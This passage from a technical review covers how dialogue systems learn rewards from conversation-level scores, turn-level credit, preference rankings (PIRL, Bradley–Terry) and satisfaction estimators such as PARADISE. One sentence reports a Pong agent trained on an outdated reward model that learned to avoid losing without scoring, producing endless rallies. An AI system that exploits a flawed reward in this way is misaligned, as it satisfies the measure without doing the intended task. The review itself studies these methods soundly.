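El Asri and colleagues first tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with 100 states and five actions, where they knew the true rewards. They added noise to the scores and rounded them to whole numbers, as a human rater would. The resulting policies came closer to the best possible policy as the number of recordings rose from 100 to 1,000, and got worse as the noise increased.

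They also compared the method with two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms that use recordings without scores. With 300 recordings, the demonstrator had to act optimally in about 40 per cent of states for one algorithm to match the score-based method, and in about 60 per cent for the other. With 500 recordings, these figures rose to 55 and 80 per cent. Scores are therefore most useful when the recorded behaviour is mediocre, as it usually is in ordinary chats. However, the scores in these tests were sums of turn rewards, as the method assumes, so the tests could not show what happens when that assumption fails.

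The dialogue experiment used a system for scheduling appointments. Users had rated 1,734 real dialogues from 1 to 10, and the researchers fitted a model that predicted such ratings from the number of turns, speech recognition problems and task completion. This model then scored simulated dialogues, and regression turned the scores into rewards:

| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Task completion |
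|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,500 dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.79 |

The learned policies shortened calls but led to less suitable appointments. The same model supplied the training scores and the final ratings, so the experiment shows that regression can find rewards that raise the predicted rating, but not whether real users would have preferred the shorter calls.

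### Adding the listener's face

A single score is much harder to divide among the turns of a long conversation. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations that last 31 minutes on average. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. These ratings come from the participants rather than a third party, but dividing them among turns poses the same problem.

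The researchers trained a reward model to score each utterance from the text alone. One part of the training pushed the utterance scores to add up to the participant's rating. The other pushed each score towards 1 if the listener's face showed a positive emotion in response, and towards 0 if it did not. They then used the reward model to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Crowd workers read conversation histories with replies from several versions and said which chatbots they would talk to again:

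| Reward | Squared error in the total | Difference in reward between positive and other facial reactions | Would talk to it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | – | – | 28.0% |
| Rating only | 172–188 | 0.007–0.008 | 11.3% |
| Face only | 1,546 | 0.256 | 26.0% |
| Rating and face | 177 | 0.063 | 41.7% |

For comparison, guessing the average rating for every conversation gives an error of 245. The rating-only reward model fitted the totals about as well as any other, but training on it made Llama 2 much less popular. Lee and colleagues found that its scores barely varied from turn to turn. A nearly even split can add up to the right total without showing which turns helped, so a good fit to the total is weak evidence that a model assigns credit well.

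The facial cue evidently supplied some of the missing information, although people also smile out of politeness. The popularity figures also call for some caution, because crowd workers judged single replies, while the original ratings covered half an hour of conversation. Only 17.3 per cent said they would talk again to the source of the real human replies, probably because transcribed speech such as "Uh huh. Yeah." reads badly. The researchers also trained each version only once.

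### Credit assigned by a language model

A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025), replaced the regression with a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini received a CANDOR transcript and the participant's final rating, with instructions to divide the rating among the other speaker's utterances. Each utterance could get a positive, negative or zero score, and the scores had to add up to the rating. A second version also received written descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze, nods and facial expressions.

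In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. The text-only version scored the question as neutral or slightly positive, presumably because asking showed interest. The version with descriptions scored it as clearly negative, which the researchers attribute to signs of discomfort in the listener. A third-party rater with only a transcript would probably miss those signs too.

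Llama 2 trained on these rewards did about as well as it did with the hand-designed facial reward. In a new round of judgements on CANDOR, 21.3 per cent of workers would talk again to the version with descriptions, compared with 23.3 per cent for the earlier method and 16.3 per cent for the original model. On emotional support conversations, 39.9 per cent would talk again to the version with descriptions, up from 17.1 per cent for the original model. However, workers considered 77.0 per cent of its replies sensible, down from 92.0 per cent.

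The squared error in the total fell to 24, but this is less impressive than it looks because the training labels already added up to roughly the right total. According to the follow-up, small changes to the prompt's wording can also change the scores considerably.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, applied a similar idea to role-played social tasks such as negotiation and persuasion, where each side has a private goal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored how far a speaker had achieved the goal (G, from 0 to 10) and gave each of that speaker's utterances a contribution A between 0 and 1. The reward for an utterance was

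rₜ = G × Aₜ

The contributions did not have to add up to 1, so several utterances could get full credit. The researchers trained a small language model on GPT-4o's conversations and then compared several ways of assigning credit on 14 difficult scenarios:

| Credit for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets G | 5.61 |
| One chosen utterance gets G | 6.64 |
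| Utterances share G, with shares that add up to 1 | 6.74 |
| Each utterance gets G × A | 7.21 |
| The same for goal, relationship and knowledge, then averaged | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the whole score produced a worse model than imitation alone. The final score was 6.69 when GPT-4o labelled each utterance using only the preceding conversation, and 7.81 when it could read the whole conversation. Evidently, some utterances look useful only when the labeller can see what follows.

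Multiplying by G keeps some of the original bias. An excellent line in a failed negotiation (G = 2, A = 1) gets 2 points, while a weak line in a successful one (G = 9, A = 0.3) gets 2.7.

On 20 conversations, the correlation between GPT-4o's utterance labels and those of four human annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.77. The annotators' correlations with each other ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. GPT-4o therefore assigns credit roughly as people do, though both could be wrong about which utterances mattered. Adding relationship and knowledge to the goal in the reward raised GPT-4o's score for the trained model by 0.60, but the human score by only 0.09, from 5.80 to 5.89.

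### Rerunning the conversation

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an utterance's contribution by removing it and simulating what happens next. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. The members join one at a time, in every possible order, and each gets the average of what they add on joining. Three utterances can join in six orders. If one utterance adds 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 across those orders, its Shapley value is 0.9.

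To find the value of a set of utterances, the method keeps only those utterances and the partner's replies to them. Language models then continue the conversation twice from that point, and the value is the average final score. Ten utterances have 1,024 possible subsets, so the method samples at most 200 of them.

In one example, Mia wants to finish a video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. The expected score is 5.0 without any of Mia's four utterances and 8.0 with all of them. The method credits 0.4 of the 3-point gain to Mia saying what she wants, 0.8 to offering help, 1.5 to promising a detailed outline in five minutes, and 0.3 to closing the deal. It then rescales these values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. The closing line therefore gets a reward of 0 even though it helped a little, and the most damaging line in a negotiation that went very badly would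 also get 0.

With GPT-4o as the partner on the difficult scenarios, the trained model scored 7.18, compared with 6.68 when Feng and colleagues reran Sotopia-RL. But Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, so the size of the advantage depends on which figure is the fairer comparison. Five annotators preferred the new method's credit assignment in 67.1 per cent of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7 per cent. One weakness is that removing an utterance can leave a conversation that makes little sense. For example, Mia's offer begins "In return", which is confusing without her request, so the estimate may partly measure that confusion.

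Simulated users can also supply a score after each turn, which avoids dividing a final score. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains emotional support systems with a simulated user whose unmet needs are three coordinates. The distance from zero, √(x² + y² + z²), measures how much support the user still needs, and the reward for a reply is the reduction in that distance. If a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 4, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 4 and the reply earns 1 point. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the user's total progress. Using the distance itself as the reward would favour poor replies in conversations that were already going well. Treating Higashinaka's predicted scores as rewards has the same problem.

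An immediate reward doesn't capture a reply's later benefits, so MICA also uses the progress made over the rest of the conversation. It compares this with the progress from the same turn number in other simulated conversations that began the same way. The comparison is rough because those conversations have usually diverged by that turn.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model:

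| Training | Emotional support score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9 |
| GRPO, with one reward per conversation | 73.6 |
| REINFORCE++, with one reward per conversation | 74.2 |
| REINFORCE++, with turn rewards | 78.3 |
| MICA | 84.2 |

The two REINFORCE++ results are the most useful comparison because they use the same learning algorithm. Turn rewards added 4.1 points, and MICA's way of combining immediate and later progress added another 5.9. Training and testing used the same framework for simulating and scoring users, although different language models ran it, so the results may overstate the benefit for real people.

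*EIBench* (2026) also uses a simulator's turn-by-turn updates for training, but evaluates systems only on the final result. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that what counts as good support changes during a conversation. Its method writes new scoring criteria for each turn, and adding these criteria to MICA improved performance on three benchmarks.

### When turn-level scores are worth the cost

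Scoring every turn takes more work per chat than giving one overall score, but it may make it possible to use far fewer chats. The 1,260 NTT chats contain 28,681 listener acts, or about 23 for every overall score, though a rater has to read the whole chat in either case. In each round of Higashinaka's test, one model learned from turn-level scores for 90 chats, with about 2,000 listener acts, while the others learned from overall scores for 1,250 chats. The model trained on turn-level scores was better at predicting turn-level satisfaction.

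Mixing turn-level and overall scores may be cheaper still. If turn-level scores helped mainly by showing which scores are common, a small sample of them could correct a model trained mostly on overall scores. Higashinaka's group did not test this.

Turn-level scores are most useful when a turn has an immediate and visible effect, as with a misheard street name in the bus calls that raters scored for Interaction Quality. They are less useful when a turn has its effect later. Higashinaka's rater could not read ahead, so she could not give a dull question credit for the story it led to five turns later. The poor result for Sotopia-RL's labels without later context suggests that such context can matter a great deal, at least in negotiations. A rater could read to the end before scoring the turns, but would then judge them with knowledge the participant didn't have.

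Language models can reduce the cost of labelling. In the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), a model scores each reply from 1 to 5 using the user's profile and a memory of the user's other conversations. It first checks whether the reply meets that user's minimum standard, then whether it is excellent. This directly estimates satisfaction at each turn, but a satisfied user may still be reacting to something that happened earlier.

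### Why recordings cannot prove what caused a score

Suppose half of all speakers are cheerful and give every chat a 6, while the other half are tired and give every chat a 3. Listeners joke with 80 per cent of the cheerful speakers and 20 per cent of the tired ones. Chats with a joke then average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, and chats without one average 3.6. If the data do not record the speaker's mood, regression will estimate that a joke adds 1.8 points, although jokes have no effect. Collecting more chats would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

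The same recordings are also consistent with jokes really adding 1.8 points. No method of dividing the scores can show which explanation is correct, because the transcripts and scores are the same under both. A language model that assigns credit may be better at identifying the more plausible explanation, but that ability comes from its training, not from the recordings.

Higashinaka's listening model is a realistic example. Its states for the highest score often produced positive evaluations, and those for the lowest score often produced negative ones. The researchers suggest that a good listener might therefore get speakers to talk about things they like, but speakers with something pleasant to talk about may also have better chats whatever the listener does.

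The same problem arises in counselling data. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) examines which counsellor habits a service could use to assign conversations. It finds that simple comparisons between conversations can mix the effects of these habits with the effects of circumstances. For example, conversations that reached a proper close were much longer than those in which the person being counselled disengaged. Counsellors have more time to do almost anything in a long conversation, which makes many kinds of behaviour appear linked to success.

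Researchers can settle the question by randomly assigning whether the listener jokes. In the example, both groups would then average 4.5. But detecting small effects takes many conversations. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference requires about 900 conversations in each group, and that tests only one act. Removing utterances in a simulator takes much less effort and also tests cause and effect, but only for the simulated partner, so researchers would still have to try jokes with tired people to learn whether they cheer them up.

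## Using the order of ratings instead of their size

Dividing a rating among turns treats it as an amount, but ratings may only show how chats rank against each other. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami therefore ignored the size of the NTT ratings and learned a reward function from their order in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012).

### Ranks and amounts

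An ordinal scale records only order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Seven-point ratings are at least ordinal, but the rater's instructions don't ensure that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 6 to 7.

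This matters when someone averages or adds the ratings. Suppose a cautious policy always produces chats rated 4, while a risky policy produces a 2 half the time and a 7 the other half. The risky policy has the higher average rating, 4.5. But the rater may find a 4 nearly as pleasant as a 7 and a 2 miserable, so that ratings of 2, 4 and 7 stand for 1, 6 and 8 units of satisfaction. The cautious policy then averages 6 units and the risky one 4.5, so changing the assumed spacing between ratings reverses which policy looks better, even though the ratings are the same.

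Adding up rewards over a conversation also requires a meaningful zero. If each turn earns between 1 and 7 points, a dull extra turn worth 2 raises the total. If the same scale runs from −3 to 3, that turn is worth −2 and lowers the total. The ratings are equally spaced on both scales, but only the first gives a system a reason to prolong a conversation with dull turns.

### Harsh and lenient raters

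Raters may also use the scale differently. Sugiyama and colleagues give the example of a harsh rater who scores a dialogue 3 and a lenient rater who scores it 6, although both use the same relative standard. In this made-up example, they agree completely about which chats are better:

| Chat | Harsh rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

Suppose the harsh rater scores only B and C, and the lenient rater scores only A. Pooling their scores gives 5 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, so the worst chat appears to tie with the best. Comparing only scores from the same rater avoids this mistake. The harsh rater's scores rank C above B, and A is left unranked because the lenient rater scored no other chat.

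Another option is to rescale each rater's scores to the same average and spread, as Engelbrecht's group did with callers. This works if one rater's scale is a shifted or stretched version of the other's. That isn't true here, because the harsh rater's gap from B to C is twice the gap from A to B, while the lenient rater's two gaps are equal. Uneven scales like these don't change the order of the ratings, provided that a better chat never gets a lower score.

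Using the order of ratings does not help when raters disagree about which chat is better, or when one rater's standard drifts over time. It also discards information, since a small difference in ratings counts as much as a large one.

### How the algorithm works

Sugiyama and colleagues call their method preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning (PIRL). It searches for a reward function that ranks the recorded chats in the same order as the rater did.

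The state s is the speaker's latest dialogue act and the action a is the listener's reply. The unknown reward r(s, s′) depends on two consecutive acts by the speaker, for instance a greeting followed by a self-disclosure. With 32 dialogue acts, there are 1,024 rewards to learn. The listener's act has no reward of its own, and its value depends on how the speaker is likely to respond.

The value of a reply looks two steps ahead:

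Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Σₛ″ P(s″ | s′, a′) r(s′, s″) ]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the speaker's next act is s′. The formula averages the reward for the speaker's next act, then adds the discounted reward expected after the listener's best following reply. Adding these values over chat i gives its simulated rating:

eᵢ = Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Training then proceeds as follows:

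1. For each pair of chats, record o = 1 if the rater scored chat i higher than chat j, and o = −1 if lower. Leave out ties.
2. Start with a guess for every reward.
3. Calculate Q and the simulated rating of every chat.
4. Find the pairs that the simulated ratings put in the wrong order. For each one, calculate o × (∂eᵢ/∂r − ∂eⱼ/∂r), the direction that raises the better chat's simulated rating relative to the worse one's.
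5. Add up these directions and use them to update the rewards. The researchers used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that chooses the size of each step.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the share of correctly ordered pairs stops improving.

This example of one update uses made-up numbers and a simplified reward that depends only on whether the speaker's next act is a self-disclosure or a brief acknowledgement. The speaker discloses something with probability 0.8 after a question and 0.5 after a filler such as "Uh". The starting rewards are 0 for disclosure and 1 for acknowledgement, and γ = 0.9. Chat A contains three questions and has the higher rating, while chat B contains three fillers.

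| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for disclosure | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward for acknowledgement | 1 | 0.1 |
| Value of a question | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 1.406 |
| Value of a filler | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 1.166 |
| Simulated rating of chat A | 1.95 | 4.22 |
| Simulated rating of chat B | 2.85 | 3.50 |

At first, the simulated ratings put B above A. Each question makes disclosure 0.3 more likely than a filler does, so over three turns the update direction is +0.9 for disclosure and −0.9 for acknowledgement. A step of size 1 in that direction corrects the order. The pair then stops affecting the rewards, however small the gap between the chats.

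The method needs only one score per chat. Sugiyama and colleagues contrast it with an earlier algorithm that required people to judge new sequences in every round of training, and another that required them to compare individual actions. A program can turn 700 scores into as many as 244,650 pairs without collecting more ratings. These pairs are far from independent, though, because they come from the same 700 scores.

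### Predicting the other rater's order

The researchers tested PIRL on the NTT listening chats, which two outsiders had scored. In the main test, they trained it on one rater's scores and checked whether it could predict the other rater's order for 459 different chats. They used only pairs of chats whose scores differed by at least two points, since smaller differences might be accidental. In a second test, they used only the 711 chats on which the two raters roughly agreed and held out 111 of them.

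They compared PIRL with two other methods. The first, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, maximizes the probability of the recorded conversations. It cannot use scores, so they trained it only on chats rated 4 or higher, which left 113 chats in the main test and 88 in the filtered one. The second, profit sharing, is a reinforcement learning method that used the ratings directly as rewards.

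In the table, "top 15" is the average human rating of the 15 chats that each method ranked highest, and "bottom 15" is the average for the 15 it ranked lowest:

| Method | All chats: rank correlation | Top 15 | Bottom 15 | Filtered chats: rank correlation | Top 15 | Bottom 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIRL | 0.200 | 4.66 | 3.46 | 0.363 | 5.06 | 3.86 |
| Ratings as reward | 0.069 | 4.46 | 4.13 | 0.218 | 4.46 | 3.40 |
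| Maximum entropy | −0.001 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 0.285 | 4.66 | 3.93 |
| The other human rater | 0.211 | 4.90 | 2.86 | 0.817 | 6.80 | 1.33 |

PIRL had the highest correlation of the three methods in both tests, and it ordered significantly more pairs correctly. In the main test, it predicted one rater's order almost as well as the other rater did. Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that it could serve as an evaluation simulator, a program that stands in for a human judge.

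That conclusion depends on a very low standard. If the two raters' scores are equally noisy measurements of a shared judgement, a perfect predictor of that judgement would correlate with either rater at about √0.211 = 0.46, well above PIRL's 0.200. When the researchers kept only chats on which the raters agreed, the human correlation rose to 0.817 but PIRL's reached just 0.363. The filtered test has 111 chats, so each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.18 either way, and the differences between the three methods there are uncertain.

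The experiment also didn't test whether PIRL can correct for harsh and lenient raters, because all the training scores in the main test came from one person. Profit sharing differs from PIRL both in using the size of the ratings and in how it assigns credit to acts. A fairer test would have fitted the same simulated ratings to the scores by regression, as El Asri's group later did with turn rewards, and compared the results.

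Another complication is that the researchers added 200 random sequences of dialogue acts to the training data and gave them the lowest rating. They did this because people rarely produce disastrous conversations, so the recordings contain few examples of what to avoid. But most of the training pairs include one of these sequences. In the filtered data, 300 development chats produced 16,768 usable pairs. If the 300 real training chats produced about as many, nearly four-fifths of the 75,414 training pairs compared a real chat with a random sequence. A similar calculation gives about two-thirds for the main test.

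PIRL therefore got much more training in telling human conversation from noise than in telling good listening from poor. The random sequences may have partly served the same purpose as the smoothness reward in Meguro's listening agent. The test chats were all real, so easy comparisons with random sequences did not inflate the reported correlations.

### What the method leaves out

PIRL treats the speaker's latest act as the whole state. If the speaker has just disclosed a habit, the method gives a question the same value whether it would be the listener's first or fifth in a row. It also doesn't estimate the speaker's hidden mood or wish to talk, although the original listening agent was built to handle this partial observability. These simplifications keep the number of states small enough to learn from several hundred chats. The reward can still discourage some loops, for example by giving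 very little value to a move from one greeting to another.

The simulated rating is a sum over turns, so it also depends on the chat's length. Ten turns worth 0.5 each add up to 5, while twenty duller turns worth 0.3 each add up to 6. Training could correct this by giving dull turns negative values, but the formula has no separate term for length. Dividing by the number of turns would be a simple fix, but it would also remove from the rating any real connection between a chat's length and its quality.

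Adding up Q values also counts some later rewards twice, because each value already includes the reward expected after the next reply. That expected reward is calculated as if the listener will give the best available reply, so a chat gets credit for opportunities that the listener missed.

The most serious limitation is that PIRL only ranked existing chats, and nobody talked to a system that used its rewards. The researchers treated the 15 highest-ranked chats as a guide to what such a system would produce, but a system that always picks the highest-valued act can create sequences unlike any human chat, as Meguro's endless greetings showed. They planned a Wizard of Oz test in 2012, but Sugiyama's 2016 thesis still describes online evaluation as future work. The conversational agent in the thesis chooses dialogue acts with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, "for simplification".

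### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward models used to train language models also learn from pairs. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the basis of the standard reward model. If items A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

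For example, if conversation A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that the judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P for each choice, where P is the probability the model gave that choice. The loss here is 0.37 if the judge prefers A and 1.17 if the judge prefers B, so training changes the scores more when the model gave the judge's choice a low probability.

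The Bradley–Terry model makes the size of a difference between scores meaningful, even though each judgement records only an order. If judges prefer A to B 69 per cent of the time, and B to a third conversation, C, equally often, the model places A 1.6 points above C and predicts that 83 per cent will prefer A. PIRL's rewards have no fixed unit, because doubling them all leaves every pair in the same order. The Bradley–Terry scale still depends on an assumption about how judges make errors, and it has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

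In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry model to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model gave every step a reward, and the sum of a clip's rewards was its score. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

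This resembles PIRL, which also adds up values over a sequence and fits them to pairwise orders. Christiano and colleagues mention the NTT work once, in a list of ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They cite *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (2012), the English-language paper on PIRL, and the same list includes El Asri's score-based method. But they say their basic approach follows work by Akrour and colleagues, and their way of asking for comparisons follows Wilson and colleagues. Nothing in their paper indicates that PIRL directly influenced their method.

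Unlike Sugiyama and colleagues, who derived comparisons from scores, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips directly. The clips in each pair had the same number of steps, which avoided PIRL's length problem. Christiano's group also collected new comparisons as the policy changed. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. PIRL could face a similar problem in use, because its ratings all came from a fixed set of human chats.

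Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both as training targets, using a program that knew the true reward to provide them. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where reward sizes varied widely, but neither target was consistently better on Atari games. The test did not measure the effect of human error, because the program's scores were exact.

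### Scores and comparisons for whole conversations

People can compare two backflips in a few seconds, but to compare two conversations they must read or hear both and remember them. Still, there is some evidence in favor of using comparisons for written material. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Carlson and Montgomery in which scores inferred from people's comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. The 2025 paper adds, however, that many studies of either method don't properly compare it with the other.

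People don't always agree when they compare whole conversations either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked annotators which of two simulated hotel or restaurant dialogues would satisfy the user more. Across 175 pairs, annotators agreed 47.4 per cent of the time when they could call a tie, and 65.1 per cent of the time on pairs with a clear winner. The two NTT raters' scores ordered pairs the same way nearly as often. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but asking directly for a preference evidently doesn't guarantee much better agreement.

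Raters probably disagree partly because they attend to different parts of a conversation. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) gives this as a reason why three outsiders' ratings of whole dialogues agreed poorly, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.25 on every measure (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two raters who remember different moments may also prefer different conversations, so asking them to compare conversations instead of scoring each one would not remove this source of disagreement.

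Raters agree more when the result is easier to observe. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, collected comparisons of 200 spoken conversations about booking or changing a flight. When ties were left out, individual raters matched the others 84.2 per cent of the time on how well the agent completed the task and 86.7 per cent on how human it sounded.

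Züfle and colleagues also had language models judge the CANDOR video conversations, either by scoring each transcript separately or by comparing two directly. The participants' own survey answers determined the correct order. On easy pairs, with one very successful and one very unsuccessful conversation, Qwen3.5-27B chose correctly 91.0 per cent of the time when it compared transcripts, and 90.3 per cent when the researchers compared its separate scores. On more typical pairs, the figures were 64.8 and 62.8 per cent. Always choosing the longer transcript was correct for 83.2 per cent of the easy pairs and 61.3 per cent of the typical ones.

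Some other models were far worse at comparisons. Two of them chose the conversation shown first about 90 per cent of the time, so their direct comparisons were nearly useless, even though their separate scores contained useful information. A reward can also learn a shortcut, such as conversation length, that fails on other data. Longer conversations tended to be better in CANDOR, but for the flight calls, choosing the shorter one was right 65.0 per cent of the time on task completion.

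Comparisons can also exaggerate unimportant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the response that a language-model judge had ranked lower and made it more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35 per cent of direct comparisons but only 9 per cent of the orders implied by separate scores. On another set of responses, which followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave tied scores at least 84 per cent of the time but called a tie in at most 7.3 per cent of comparisons. Scores seem safer here, although a judge that gave every response the same score would also be unaffected by such changes. The experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show that people have the same weakness.

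Researchers also have to decide what the two conversations in a training pair should share. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that most preference data contrast only the last reply, partly because comparing two long conversations takes a lot of work. They added about 31,000 generated pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones. In each generated pair, one assistant received instructions that made its replies worse over several turns. A reward model trained on the combined data selected replies that led to better three-turn conversations, as rated by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini had also generated the extra pairs and played the user, so people might not see the same improvement.

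*InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected human preferences between individual turns and between whole conversations, using conversations that mix text and images. It found that modelling the turn-level preferences captured human judgements better than modelling the conversation-level ones. This favours comparing shorter stretches, but most of these conversations involve tasks such as editing an image, where a single turn is easier to judge than in a friendly chat.

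*MUSIC* and *InterMT* both train reward models on relative judgements, which do not show whether the winner was good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to restore that information with a model that assigns a probability to each level on a rating scale. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, so only the order of the levels matters. Extra labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" tie the levels to absolute quality. The method improved accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. However, turning the probabilities into an average rating for reinforcement learning would bring back the assumption that the levels are equally spaced.

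Researchers can also keep the scores and correct for differences between judges. Züfle and colleagues propose that every new judge score the same 32 CANDOR conversations, which the participants have already rated. They then shift and rescale the judge's scores to match the average and spread of the participants' ratings. This brought the language models' scores much closer to a common scale, including on the flight calls, which weren't used in the calibration. The method doesn't change how a judge ranks the conversations, so it can correct scores that are too harsh but not a wrong ranking. The 32 conversations last almost 18 hours in total, so scoring them takes a person much longer than a language model.

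## Predicting the outsider's score and using the prediction as reward

A person can score a fixed set of recordings, but a system that learns by talking keeps producing new conversations. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues trained policies for five subjects at three noise levels in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017). They did three runs of 1,000 simulated conversations for each combination, or 45,000 conversations for every reward function they compared. If each conversation took two minutes to hear, a rater would need 1,500 hours per reward function.

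Researchers train a satisfaction estimator, a model that predicts the score a person would give a conversation. Once trained on a few hundred scored conversations, it can supply a reward after every new one. The dialogue policy learns to maximize the predicted score, so errors in the prediction become errors in the reward.

### PARADISE

The best-known early estimator is a linear formula for user satisfaction, which Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997:

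Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, corrected for chance, and each cᵢ measures something the system should minimize, such as the number of utterances. N rescales every measure to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the weights are comparable. Users fill in a satisfaction questionnaire, and linear regression finds the weights that best predict their answers. The formula can then estimate satisfaction without the questionnaire.

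Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for two train-timetable systems. System A completes more of its tasks (an average κ of 0.83, against 0.66 for system B), but it needs 27 utterances per call to repair misunderstandings, while B needs about 10. Regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so B scores higher overall. The researchers warn against applying a formula from one system or task to another without checking that it still holds.

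In 2000, Walker, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used such a formula as the reward for ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. ELVIS first tried out different strategies at random in 219 calls with 73 users. Regression on the users' satisfaction scores then gave

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

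Completion is whether the user reported finishing the task, and recognition is how well the system understood the user. Rejections are the utterances the system said it had not understood. Their weight is unexpectedly positive, perhaps because the recognition score already counts rejections against the system. The formula accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and it did about as well on calls Walker had held out.

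The formula's value for each call became the reward for that call's final state. The learned policy told users what they could say, instead of letting them lead, and immediately read out the first matching message. Six new users gave it an average satisfaction score of 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 for the training calls.

Part of that gain came from dropping a bad option, because the training calls in which the system led had already averaged 28.9. Only six people made the 18 test calls. But the users supplied the final scores themselves, so the result doesn't depend on the formula that trained the policy. This is a stronger kind of test than most later work used.

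The ELVIS formula could not reward a live system automatically, because it needed users to report whether they had succeeded and someone to compare by hand what they said with what the system understood. PARADISE formulas also usually score a call only after it ends. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, researchers now use PARADISE much less because newer chatbots are too complex for it.

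### Predicting Interaction Quality

Interaction Quality replaces the questionnaire with outsiders' scores for each exchange. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) built the first estimator of these scores using the 200 Pittsburgh bus calls. They used the median of the three raters' scores as the target because the three raters all gave different scores to 21 per cent of the exchanges.

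Their estimator was a support vector machine, which separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Telling five scores apart requires several such boundaries. According to the paper's abstract, the result came from 52 automatic features, but these include labels that people added by hand for dialogue acts and the caller's emotion. The best fully automatic version used 20 features selected from 47.

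That version reached an unweighted average recall of 61.6 per cent. Recall is the share of exchanges with a given score that the estimator gets right, and the unweighted average counts all five scores equally:

| Raters' score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted | 86.6% | 64.5% | 51.9% | 40.8% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

This measure is useful because high scores are common. An estimator that always answered 5 would be right for about a third of the exchanges, but its unweighted average recall would be only 20 per cent. The table also shows that the estimator was weakest on exchanges scored 2, where detecting that a call is going wrong might matter most.

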